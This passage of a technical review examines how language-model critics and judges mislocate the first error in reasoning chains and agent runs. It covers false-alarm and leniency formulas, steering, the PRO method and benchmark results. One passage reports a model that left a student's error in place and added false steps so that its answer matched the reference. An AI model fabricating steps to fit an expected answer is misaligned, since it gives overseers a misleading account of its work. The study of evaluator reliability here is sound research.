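Evaluators should run the original and the changed version at the same time, because a judge's answers can change over time. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a judge of agent runs whose answers on the same input changed a great deal between August and October. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, the share it caught moved by up to 54 percentage points. The study's design is also useful because it varies what the judge sees separately from what it has to do, so the effect of one isn't mistaken for the effect of the other.

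The easiest change is to the instructions. Naagarajan and Streif told a judge that when an agent gives up, the step to name is the one where it gives up. On one set of runs, the judge's average named position moved from 14% to 54% of the way through, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 85%. On another set, the position moved from 28% to 73%, and accuracy rose from 5% to 31%. Much of the apparent early bias came from the judge using a different definition of the error.

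*Auditing Failure Attribution* also tested the effect of adding text after the error. In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so the paper added harmless, task-related reasoning through to the end. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Of the 67 answers that had been correct and then changed, 52 moved to a later step, 14 moved to an earlier one, and one was invalid. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored 99.7% to 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points, and every answer they lost moved to a later step. They had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which no measurement on the original runs could have shown.

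Removing the text after an error tests whether a critic needs to see later symptoms to locate it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses a version of this test to score how much each action contributes to an agent's goal. Its judges first see an action and what came before it, then the immediate result, and then 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining run. In one task, where an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, a judge connected the heating with the steps that prepared for it when shown the full run, but not when shown only the immediate results.

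The same staging would suit first-error location, but if the text stops at the error, late blame disappears automatically because the critic can't name a later step. The useful measure is therefore how many of the late answers become exact and how many become misses. If most become misses, the critic probably depended on later symptoms of the error.

Inserting harmless steps before the error has only partial precedents as a test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* added a neutral sentence to every step before the error, and the accuracy of three small models changed by less than two points, but the error kept its step number. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads agent runs with extra steps, but to see whether a judge comparing two runs prefers the longer one. A direct test might put three correct restatements before step 4 of the theatre solution, so that the multiplication becomes step 7. A critic that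 finds the multiplication will then name step 7, while one that favours the fourth position will still name step 4. The extra steps also give the critic more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the error.

Merging and splitting steps to measure this bias is also mostly a proposal. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* splits a passage into finer units when its checks disagree about it, but it does this to find the error, not to measure whether a critic errs early or late. Changing the step boundaries can greatly change the measurement. If steps 4 to 7 of the theatre solution are merged into one, the critic that stopped at 48.8 goes from three steps late to exactly right, even though its reading hasn't improved. To compare versions, researchers should map the critic's answer in each one back to its place in the original text.

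Another untried test of direction is to hide the final outcome by removing the final answer, or the notice that the run failed, and leaving everything else in place. If late misses then become rarer, the critic was probably working back from the bad result and stopping too soon. The prompt must allow "no error" as an answer whether the outcome is shown or hidden, because a critic required to name a step can infer that the run failed. Reordering the steps is a separate test, which checks whether a critic prefers certain positions regardless of their content.

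## When critics blame a step that comes too early

Each sound step before an error gives a critic another chance to raise a false alarm, so early blame becomes more likely the later the error occurs. Suppose a critic reads from the top, wrongly rejects each sound step with probability a, and stops at the first step it rejects. An error at step t has t − 1 sound steps before it, so the chance of early blame is

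1 − (1 − a)ᵗ⁻¹.

With a = 0.03, the chance of early blame is about 6% for an error at step 3 and 46% for an error at step 21. In the second case, the early answers fall around step 9 or 10 on average, far from the error. To keep early blame below 10% in that case, the critic could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 190.

The critic's skill at recognising the error makes no difference to this figure. (A critic that also overlooks errors will sometimes blame a later step instead, which calls for a fuller model. Rollout labelling with a weak completer can also place the error too early, but because of failed continuations, not false alarms.)

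### Whether false alarms are independent

The formula assumes that a is the same for every step of every solution and that rejections are independent. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain solutions. A critic that rejects every step in 3% of solutions, and no sound step in the rest, still has an average a of 0.03, but it blames too early in only 3% of solutions, whether the error is at step 3 or step 21. Whenever a critic rejects sound steps more often in some solutions than in others, the formula overstates early blame for the same average a.

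False rejections can be extremely clustered. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of agents. Depending on the model, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case of their task, good or bad. These programs judge whole outputs, so the result is only an analogy for critics that judge steps.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, provide figures for a more direct check. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. They asked three models whether a single step followed from the steps before it, and separately asked them to find the first faulty step in a whole solution, if there was one. Using the median solution length of 13 steps, the formula can predict how often a model will report an error in a correct solution from how often it rejects a correct step.

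| | Flagged a single sound step | Formula's prediction for 13 sound steps | Flagged a whole sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 79% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 99% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 10.4% | 76% | 40.4% |

All three flagged far fewer solutions than the formula predicts. Clustering may explain part of the gap, but the change of task probably matters too. A critic that reads a whole solution and gives one answer doesn't make 13 separate decisions, and it can use later steps to settle a doubt about an earlier one. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected single steps almost three times as often as GPT-4.1 but flagged fewer whole solutions. Anyone using the formula should therefore measure *a* with the prompt the critic will actually get. The whole-solution rates in the table imply that *a* is about 4% to 6% per step.

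One experiment in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* comes closer to a literal scan. Eight critics judged solutions to physics questions one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and the first step a critic objected to was taken as the location of the error. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged only 18% of the sound solutions without a false alarm, compared with 97% for Claude Fable 5. If those solutions had about ten steps, the false alarm rate per step, *a*, was roughly 16% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.

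On average, the critics found the exact step in 19.6% of flawed solutions when they read step by step, against 26.1% when they read the whole solution at once. The reported averages imply that they flagged about 35% of sound solutions either way, so more false alarms don't seem to be the reason, but they missed slightly more errors when reading step by step.

### An early bias in the counts

Mittal and Arike also measured the direction of the misses. They had a model replace one step in each of the 450 solutions with a plausible but inconsistent version, somewhere between 30% and 90% of the way through, and left the other steps alone. The steps that the critics named came before the planted error by an average of 0.82 steps for GPT-4.1, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.20 for o4-mini. (These averages appear to leave out missed errors.)

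Random guesses would also be early on average here, because the planted errors lie slightly past the middle. A better measure is the share of the total distance by which a critic missed that was in the early direction, which can be calculated from these averages and the average size of the misses. This share was 72% for GPT-4.1, 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 90% for o4-mini, while uniform guessing on 13-step solutions would give about 57%. So o4-mini has a clear early bias, GPT-4.1 has a moderate one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is not far from what guessing would give.

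Although o4-mini raised the fewest false alarms and found the exact step most often, it leans furthest toward early steps. The same calculation suggests why. Its early misses add up to about the same distance as GPT-4.1's, but its late misses add up to less than a third as much. A critic that rarely overlooks the error has few late misses to offset its early ones, so it can look more biased than a weaker critic.

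Mittal and Arike think the critics flag the first suspicious step and stop looking for the real error. The scanning formula supports this explanation. With the values of a implied by the whole-solution false alarms, it predicts early blame in 33% of solutions for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 23% for o4-mini. The critics named a wrong step, early or late, in 32%, 33% and 26% of solutions, respectively. False alarms alone could therefore account for most of their wrong locations. Some of the misses were late, however, so the formula's prediction must be a little too high for at least GPT-4.1.

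### Why critics reject sound steps

When critics reject a sound step, they often object to its style. Zhou and colleagues looked at failures of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on ProcessBench. One solution calculated the area of a 4-yard by 5-yard rectangle, and the critic rejected the step because the dimensions were "not clearly defined in the diagram". Another squared 2.8284 and wrote 8. The critic agreed with the result but counted the decimal approximation as an error. When the critic wrongly accepted a step, it tended to restate the faulty calculation instead of redoing it.

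Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic's written check of a step often justified a verdict it had already reached. The critic writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. If the verdict comes first, the critic's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it writes) at the blank line before a paragraph should already differ depending on whether that paragraph accepts or rejects the step.

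To find that difference, they had the critic check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes passed everything. They then computed

strictness direction = average activation before a correct rejection − average activation before a wrong acceptance.

They built a leniency direction in the same way from 500 correct solutions, subtracting the average activation before wrong rejections from the average before correct acceptances. They then changed the critic's strictness on new solutions by adding a multiple of one direction to the activation at every blank line and rescaling the result to its original length. On the competition problems in ProcessBench's MATH subset, the critic passed 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the best strict setting and raised 56.5% fewer false alarms on correct solutions with the best lenient setting.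 The effect was strongest around layer 22 of the model's 36.

Applying the strict direction everywhere catches more errors but also rejects more correct work, and prompts can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that told critics to recalculate and to be as critical as possible. On grade-school problems, the small Qwen3-1.7B then located 22.2% of errors, up from 17.9%, but passed only 76.7% of correct solutions, down from 96.4%. If those solutions had about five steps, *a* would have risen from 0.7% to 5%, and the formula's rate of early blame for an error at step 4 would have risen from 2% to 15%. On the MATH subset, however, the same prompt raised both accuracies for the larger Qwen3-8B.

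Their own method, VerifySteer, is meant to avoid the trade-off by choosing a direction for each solution. A small classifier uses the critic's activations to estimate whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the critic stricter on solutions that are probably flawed and more lenient on those that are probably correct. It leaves the activations at a blank line unchanged if they already point the right way. On ProcessBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 69.9 with the critical prompt to 72.3. On the harder proofs of Hard2Verify, it raised the score of FARE-20B, a model trained specifically as an evaluator, from 41.5 to 51.1. FARE-20B located more errors (37.3%, up from 28.5%) and also passed more sound proofs (81.0%, up from 76.2%).

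These results measure early blame only indirectly, because the false alarms come from correct solutions. A critic that rejects a sound step in a correct solution would presumably also reject similar steps that come before an error in a flawed one. A direct test would make a critic stricter on flawed solutions and check whether it blames earlier steps.

Critics also reject whole proofs that experts have verified. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) divides these false rejections into two types. In the first, the critic penalises a proof for omitting a routine derivation or for a harmless flaw in presentation. In the second, it rejects a proof for using a different but equivalent convention, such as building a standard family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones.

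Strictness can also change with the material. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which contained a medical error in one of the two notes. Thirteen models did worse than random guessing at flagging the note with the error and clearing the other. A model could flag too many notes in one language and pass too many in another, so a false-alarm rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

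### Blame that spreads back from a wrong ending

A visibly wrong conclusion may lead a critic to doubt the sound steps before it. Qian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *PRISM-Bench*, call this "back-propagated blame". They collected 1,027 visual puzzles from materials for China's civil service examination and wrote a correct step-by-step solution to each. They then picked a step at random and had OpenAI's o3 insert one error into it and rewrite all the later steps to follow from that error. The earlier steps stayed identical. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.5, found the altered step in 60.9% of puzzles.

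One puzzle asks for six figures to be sorted into two groups. The solution correctly puts the asymmetric figures 1, 3 and 4 in one group and the symmetric figures 2, 5 and 6 in the other. This grouping matches option C, but the altered last step picks option D. Qwen3.5-VL-9B blamed the step before the altered one and wrongly labeled figure 4 symmetric.

Qian and colleagues observed this pattern in a qualitative review and give that one example, but they did not count how often it occurred. They report that the models averaged only 37.6% when the steps were right and the final deduction was wrong, compared with 57.8% when the error was an unwarranted extrapolation. But when the error is in the last step, any other step a critic names must be too early, even if the critic picks it at random. The same review describes models that blamed a conspicuous contradiction late in the solution and overlooked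 the small visual detail that had caused it. So back-propagated blame occurs in PRISM-Bench, but nobody knows how common it is or whether it is more common than late blame.

The drop in accuracy on later errors is compatible with false alarms accumulating over the steps before the error. Google's Gemma 3 27B found 68.4% of errors at step 2 but only 32.8% of those at step 6. False alarms would explain the whole decline only if the model wrongly rejected about 17% of sound steps. Later errors may also be harder to find.

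### Telling the critic about the outcome

If a wrong ending can push blame backwards, then telling a critic that the answer is wrong might make early blame more common. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* suggests the opposite. Eight critics read 237 solutions to difficult physics questions, 107 of which contained an error, and tried to name the first false step. What they knew about the correct answer varied:

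| What the critic received | Exact step found, all 107 flawed solutions | Exact step found, 19 clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| Also the correct answer, presented as unverified | 29.1% | 46.1% |
| Also the correct answer, presented as known to be correct | 37.9% | 63.2% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the known correct answer | 41.8% | 69.0% |

None of these conditions shows critics where the reasoning went wrong. The correct answer shows only whether a solution's conclusion is right, and critics seem to have used it mainly to check that. When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving critics a trusted answer raised the share of errors they detected by 30 percentage points. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error.

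The 19 clearest cases are those where human annotators, a debate between language models and the final reference all placed the error at the same step. The gain is larger in these cases than in the full set, so disputed labels can't have produced it. But 19 solutions is a small sample, and annotators and models are more likely to agree on errors that are easy to see.

Across all 107 flawed solutions, giving critics a trusted answer reduced early blame from 14.7% to 11.0% and raised late blame from 20.9% to 34.7%, while missed errors fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. When critics blamed a wrong step, the share of those steps that came too late rose from 59% to 76%. Critics flagged more solutions once they had the answer, and the newly flagged ones may have had errors in different places, which could account for part of the shift. Still, early blame fell even though critics flagged more solutions.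 The paper gives this breakdown only for the full set, not for the 19 clearest cases.

Giving critics a false answer does make them blame sound steps. In another experiment, researchers gave seven critics 50 sound solutions, each with a wrong answer presented as the correct one. The share of solutions the critics flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 82.9% of the new flags named a step before the conclusion. This resembles back-propagated blame, which the researchers counted this time. It doesn't show a preference for early steps, though, because a critic picking at random from a ten-step solution would name a step before the last one 90% of the time.

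Such mistakes can happen outside an experiment. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. A developer who gives a critic the expected answer should check that answer first, because a wrong one may lead the critic to report an error in correct work.

A full reference solution gives a critic more information than an answer alone, because the critic can compare steps. When Srivatsa and colleagues supplied one, Llama 3.1 405B located 39.5% of first errors on PRM800K, up from 24.1% without it. The model located 47.9% when it first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method. The researchers' analysis of early and late misses pools all the prompts, so it can't show whether the reference shifted the misses earlier or later.

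### Early flags that may be right

Some of this early blame may be deserved, because annotators can overlook gaps in an argument that a more careful critic notices.

Many such cases depend on whether an unjustified step counts as an error. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it is not sufficiently supported. The annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* did not mark a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete. A critic given Samanta and colleagues' instruction to name the first step it cannot justify would flag gaps that those annotators had accepted in the same physics solutions. Flagging a gap before the first false step would count as early blame.

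Even the complaint about 2.8284 is partly right. Its square is about 7.9998, so the solution's "= 8" is strictly false. But the exact value in the problem was √8, and the rounding did no harm. ProcessBench treats the step as correct.

References also contain mistakes. When professional annotators audited *PRISM-Bench*, they flagged the supposedly correct reasoning or answer in 84 of 1,044 puzzles, and the researchers rewrote 31 of the solutions. Before those repairs, a critic that objected to a faulty step ahead of the planted error would have seemed to blame a step too early. People can also mark the error too late. The annotators disagreed with the planted location in 35 cases, and in 31 of those they marked a later step, where the effects of the error appeared.

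However, overlooked gaps are unlikely to explain most early flags. Mittal and Arike's critics flagged 40% to 55% of solutions in which people had approved every step. If all of those flags were right, people would have missed errors in about half of the solutions they approved. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, language models had already searched every solution for errors and debated what they found, which should have exposed many of the mistakes a human might miss. Without an answer to consult, the critics still blamed a step that came too early in 14.7% of the flawed solutions.

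Experts could determine how many of a critic's early flags are right by rechecking the flagged steps. These steps would be mixed with ones the critic accepted, and the experts would label each as false, unjustified or sound without knowing which were flagged. A flag on a false step means the reference is wrong, and a flag on an unjustified step means the critic applied a stricter standard than the annotators. Only flags on sound steps should count towards an early bias.

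## When critics blame a step that comes too late

A wrong step can agree with everything before it and conflict only with what comes after. A critic that reads forward then accepts the wrong step and objects to the later one where the conflict appears. Critics can also blame a step that comes too late simply because they overlooked an earlier error that they had enough information to catch.

### Errors that stay hidden for several steps

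*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives a medical example of how the origin of an error can escape notice. The question is what is injuring the islet cells of a ten-year-old boy who has recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. In step 2, the answer settles on a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4, which discuss genetic susceptibility and immune cells, are plausible. The only obvious mistake is in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a drug, and beta cells produce insulin). A verifier that read the steps in order blamed step 5, three steps too late.

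The gap can be much longer in agent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures in the Who&When benchmark and found that the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. A few long gaps raised the mean to 17.9 steps, and the longest was 126. In some runs, an agent gave a tool a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, and the tool reported success. A critic checking the next line would see evidence that the step had worked.

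*TrajAudit* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to find the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs. On 102 such runs, 81% of its wrong answers came after the annotated step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Two patterns recurred among its misses. In some runs, the agent adopted a flawed plan before changing any code, and the system blamed the later step where the agent first acted on the plan. In others, the faulty code appeared early but caused no obvious problem at first, and the system blamed the step where the damage was most evident.

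The 81% is weaker evidence than those two patterns. When the error is in the first fifth of a run, at least four-fifths of the steps come after it, so most wrong guesses would be late anyway. The system was also least accurate on these early errors, finding 19% to 26% of them, depending on the underlying model. It found 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run, where it could compare sound steps before the error with faulty ones after it.

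How long an error stays hidden may depend on its type. A critic can find a calculation slip by redoing the calculation. But when a student misreads the question, every later calculation can still be correct, so the steps agree with each other and conflict only with the question. This may be why the models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested blamed steps that came too late for misreadings but showed no bias toward earlier or later steps for calculation slips. Misreadings were also the most common type of error in their grade-school set, at 28.6%.

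### Checking each step against the next one

The method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, called PRO, tries to find the origin by checking each step in two directions. It needs no training and works by prompting a language model. For step i, the two checks are:

- incoming: Iᵢ = 1 if the problem and the accepted earlier steps support step i, and 0 if they don't
- outgoing: Oᵢ = 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 if it isn't

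The last step has no successor, so it passes the outgoing check automatically. A forward-only verifier stops at the first step that fails the incoming check. The exposure point is the first step that fails either check:

τ_forward = min { i : Iᵢ = 0 }

τ_exposure = min { i : Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0 }

Suppose a verifier misses the faulty multiplication in step 4 of the theatre solution. Steps 5, 6 and 7 follow correctly from the wrong number, so the incoming check first fails at step 8, where the solution rounds 48.8 children to 49. The outgoing check first fails at step 7, because the 48.8 there does not justify the 49 in step 8. So τ_forward is 8 and τ_exposure is 7.

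The paper proves that the exposure point never comes after the forward rejection, because any step that fails the incoming check counts for both. It also proves that no rule that uses only incoming checks can always recover the exposure point. Suppose every step in two solutions passes the incoming check. In one solution, step 1 is no basis for step 2, so the exposure point is step 1. In the other, every step supports the next, so there is no exposure point. A rule that uses only incoming checks gets identical input for both solutions, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

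Both proofs are sound, but they prove less than the paper's title might suggest. The definition of the exposure point includes the outgoing check, so a rule without outgoing results could hardly recover it. Neither theorem is about the origin. In the theatre solution, the exposure point is still three steps too late. Step 4 passes the outgoing check because 2,148 − 12c leads to 2,148 − 5c. An error that later steps carry forward consistently will pass this check until something conflicts with it.

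PRO therefore uses the exposure point only as a starting place. It works in three stages:

1. It runs both checks and sorts the steps into those that fail the incoming check, those that pass both, and those that pass the incoming check but fail the outgoing one.
2. For each step in the last group, it splits that step and the next into smaller units and checks them again. If the conflict disappears, PRO clears the step. The first step still under suspicion becomes the detected position.
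3. It looks for the origin. A language model proposes candidates from the whole solution, and PRO keeps up to five, including the detected position. It rewrites each candidate, runs the checks on the new version, and has the model choose one candidate in light of the results.

The rewriting test can count against the step where the error actually began. If PRO corrects step 4 of the theatre solution to 2,184, the outgoing check fails because the new step no longer leads to step 5, which still contains 2,148. The model's final choice also depends on the order of the candidates and the detected position, so it can still be right after a failed test.

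### What PRO gains

The paper compares PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), a method that checks a solution block by block and reads only forward. One test used the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, and another used 450 medical solutions, half of which had a planted error. Each cell gives GoV's percentage first and PRO's second.

| Underlying model | Maths: errors located | Maths: sound solutions passed | Medicine: errors located | Medicine: sound solutions passed |
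|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 → 68.1 | 94.8 → 94.3 | 27.6 → 40.0 | 81.8 → 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 → 76.8 | 97.4 → 90.7 | 28.9 → 38.2 | 80.4 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 33.8 → 42.2 | 59.1 → 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 → 70.5 | 93.3 → 92.8 | 12.4 → 27.1 | 88.4 → 86.7 |

On mathematics, PRO's F1 score is higher than GoV's by an average of only about 0.6 points. The percentages imply that, with Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more errors than GoV but rejected 13 more sound solutions. The medical gains are larger, between 2 and 19 points of F1, but PRO also rejected more sound solutions with every model.

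A critic that became stricter would show a similar pattern, so some of the medical gain may not come from tracing errors back. The paper counts only exact hits, but early and late counts for GoV and PRO on the same solutions would show whether PRO moved late answers back to the step where the error began.

Better support comes from an arithmetic task whose depth the researchers could vary. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 1.0 point below GoV at depth 2, then 3.5 points above it at depth 4, 7.5 at depth 6 and 9.9 at depth 8. The origin-exposure gap predicts this pattern, because an error in a deeper problem has more room to spread before it shows. But GoV's score also fell from 99.4 to 46.6 as depth increased, which left more room for any method to improve on it.

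With Qwen2.5-32B on the ProcessBench solutions, the full PRO method located 68.1% of errors. It located 58.9% without the outgoing check, 50.7% without the splitting stage and 44.9% without the search for the origin. With all three removed, it located 56.3%, so using the outgoing check and the splitting stage without the search for the origin was worse than using none of them. A developer who borrows only the outgoing check from PRO could end up with a less accurate critic.

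### Models looking for their own errors

Samanta and colleagues directly measured whether models that miss the first error blame a step that is too early or too late. They tested eight open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Each model attempted up to 100 problems per set and then searched its own wrong solutions for the first error.

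The prompt stated that the final answer was wrong and that an error can look fine for several steps before it surfaces. A model that blamed a later step did so despite being told explicitly to find the step where the error originated, "not just the symptom".

Three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) supplied the reference step. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases, and their choices lay within one step of each other in 79% and within two steps in 86%. The researchers used the step that at least two models chose, or the median if all three differed. The models all come from one developer, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

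The smaller models' answers were widely spread and tended to be late, while the larger models' answers clustered around the step the panel chose. Guessing could explain part of this late bias. The panel placed most errors in the first half of the solution, so more steps came after the error than before it. Qwen-7B's solutions had a median of five steps. If the error is at step 2 of five, a random guess is late 60% of the time, which is close to Qwen-7B's actual rate of 66%.

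Size explains only part of the difference in how often models blame a step that comes too late. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 16% of cases, and the much larger Llama 70B did it in 33%. Each model looked for errors in its own solutions, so stronger models faced different errors, often on harder problems.

The researchers then tested whether numbered steps help by joining each solution into continuous text and having each model quote the passage where the error began, instead of giving a step number. With numbered steps, 36% to 90% of answers left an error-free prefix, depending on the model, and the average was 65.5%. Without them, the range was 17% to 67% and the average was 47.5%.

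Most of that gap comes from answers that the program could not use. A quotation had to match the solution's text, and 26.9% of quoted answers failed, compared with 0.8% of answers that gave a step number. Among the usable answers, about 66% left a clean prefix with numbered steps and about 65% did without them.

A fairer comparison uses only solutions for which both formats gave a usable answer. The table shows how often each model blamed a step after the reference step.

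| Model | Solutions | Late with numbered steps | Late without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 105 | 49% | 39% | +9.5 (−1.9 to +21.0) |
| Llama 8B | 173 | 38% | 40% | −2.3 (−11.0 to +6.4) |
| Llama 70B | 171 | 33% | 29% | +4.7 (−1.8 to +11.1) |
| Qwen 7B | 100 | 66% | 62% | +4.0 (−4.0 to +12.0) |
| Qwen 14B | 181 | 30% | 45% | −15.5 (−21.5 to −9.4) |
| Qwen 32B | 184 | 31% | 39% | −8.2 (−14.7 to −1.6) |
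| GPT-OSS-20B | 148 | 16% | 17% | −0.7 (−8.1 to +6.8) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 143 | 8% | 15% | −7.0 (−12.6 to −1.4) |
| All models of 14B or more | 827 | 25% | 30% | −5.6 (−8.5 to −2.5) |

Numbered steps clearly reduced late blame for Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. For the other five models, the interval includes zero. The three smallest models show no sign of a common benefit.

One of Qwen 32B's misses shows how blaming too late a step can look reasonable. The problem is to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. The plan in step 3 is to project a vector joining the lines onto a vector perpendicular to them. That works in a plane, where there is only one perpendicular direction, but in space there are infinitely many, and most give a wrong distance. Qwen 32B blamed step 4, which picks one of these directions, while the panel blamed the plan in step 3.

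### Critics that overlook errors

An error can be visible at its own step and still get past a lenient critic. Suppose a critic catches the error with probability q when it reaches the wrong step, and with the same probability at each later step, because those steps build on the error. It will be k steps late if it overlooks the error k times and then catches it, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏq. The mean delay is

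(1 − q)/q steps.

On average, the critic is two-thirds of a step late when q = 0.6 and four steps late when q = 0.2. If the error can't be detected until g steps after its origin, the mean delay becomes g + (1 − q)/q. In the diabetes case, g is about 3 for a critic that cannot see the problem in step 2, so that critic would be about three steps late even if it were perfectly attentive.

Results from *AgentProcessBench* suggest that leniency is common. Its annotators labelled agents' steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best proprietary critic and the best open one both labelled too many steps correct, especially the open one. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. The researchers point out that a neutral step's value may become clear only from its later effects.

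The benchmark also counts later steps as wrong if they depend on an earlier error that the agent has not fixed. A critic that misses the first error but flags the steps built on it will label most steps correctly and still locate the first error too late. That would help explain why the best critic did much better at labelling steps than at finding the first error. But false alarms before the error would also widen that gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that critics tend to blame steps that come too late.

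### One critic that leans both ways

A critic can raise false alarms and also overlook errors. Suppose it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability a, as in the earlier false-alarm formula. It reaches an error at step t without a false alarm with probability s = (1 − a)ᵗ⁻¹. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

- early: 1 − s
- exact: qs
- late: (1 − q)s

Here is an illustration with invented rates, a = 0.03 and q = 0.6. The last column is the average signed deviation.

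| Error at step | Early | Exact | Late | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 56% | 38% | +0.5 |
| 7 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 0.0 |
| 12 | 28% | 43% | 29% | −1.3 |
| 21 | 46% | 33% | 22% | −4.9 |

The same critic mostly blames a step that comes too late when the error is near the start, and one that comes too early when the error is further in. Early and late misses are equally common when the error is near step 12, but the mean deviation reaches zero at about step 7, because false alarms can fall far before the error while late answers tend to come soon after it. For errors at steps 8 to 11, this critic misses late more often than early, but its average answer falls before the error. Two researchers could report opposite biases from the same answers if one counted misses and the other averaged distances.

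Early and late misses are equally likely when s = 1/(2 − q). The step where this happens depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If q stays at 0.6, it is about step 34 with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, and about step 4 with a rate of 10%.

The model assumes that the critic reads from the top, stops at its first objection and has enough text after the error to catch it eventually. With only one step after the error, as in a 13-step solution with an error at step 12, late blame would fall from 29% to 17%, and the critic would miss the error in 11% of cases. Like the false-alarm formula, the model also treats every judgement as independent, so it overstates early blame if false alarms cluster. If a critic keeps overlooking an error for the same reason, the delay will be longer than the model predicts, or the critic will never notice the error.

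Constant rates are also a simplification. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of single steps with the human labels in PRM800K. In the first fifth of a solution, the model's acceptance rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than people's. In the last fifth, the model accepted only 59.9% of steps, while people accepted 92.1%. The researchers think that the model becomes stricter as the text gets longer and that it treats how close a step is to the final answer as a sign of whether the step is sound. They also note that later steps are longer and more complex.

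If a critic with this profile scanned whole solutions, it would blame both too-late and too-early steps more often than the table suggests. Because it is lenient near the start, it would miss early errors and blame later steps instead. Because it is strict near the end, it would raise more false alarms before late errors, and these would fall closer to the error than the constant false-alarm rate implies.

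A critic that guesses at random will also blame some steps that are too early and others that are too late, so that pattern alone would not confirm the scanning model. Solution length can distinguish the two explanations. If the error is at step 3, the scanning model predicts a 6% chance that the critic blames an earlier step, whether the solution has six steps or thirty. A random guess would pick an earlier step 33% of the time in the six-step solution and 7% in the thirty-step one.

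### What the fixes can and cannot do

Numbering the steps helps mainly by giving the program a location it can use nearly every time. It also reduced late blame in some of the larger models that Samanta and colleagues tested. It adds no information about whether a step is right, so it can't help a critic that fails to recognise the error.

Forward-looking checks add information because they use the later steps, which a conventional PRM leaves out. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, added a second pass that reads the solution in reverse and scores each step from the problem and the steps after it. A small added network sets the weight of each pass at each step. For PRMs built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 24.6 to 30.2.

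The forward pass was better on steps near the end and the reverse pass on steps near the start, where each has the most context. The reverse pass should therefore help with early errors, which are followed by the most steps that a critic could wrongly blame. But F1 doesn't separate early misses from late ones, and 30.2 is still a low score. Like PRO, the reverse pass also has difficulty with consistent errors. If every later step of a solution is consistent with a misreading, reading those steps won't expose it.

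Having the critic write a corrected solution first can make it better or worse at locating errors. When Srivatsa and colleagues tried this on grade-school problems, with a reference solution to work from, five of the six models improved, locating between 61% and 65% of errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell to 19.1%, from 45.0% with no reference. It often left the student's first error in place and added false steps later to make the answer match the reference. A critic that compares the two versions would then find the first difference after the real error and blame a step that comes too late.

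Changing a critic's strictness trades one kind of miss for the other. Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a written summary of its own bias, then had it rate new steps. The gap between the share of steps it accepted and the share people accepted shrank from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points, and false alarms halved. The model had become less strict, but its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so it was hardly better at telling them apart.

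An extra check that catches more errors may also cause more false alarms, as PRO's medical results suggest. Suppose such a check raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 and a from 0.03 to 0.05 in the illustration above. For an error at step 3, exact hits would rise from 56% to 72%, and late blame would fall from 38% to 18%. For an error at step 21, late blame would also fall, from 22% to 7%, but early blame would rise from 46% to 64% and exact hits would fall from 33% to 29%.

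## Preference for certain positions in the input

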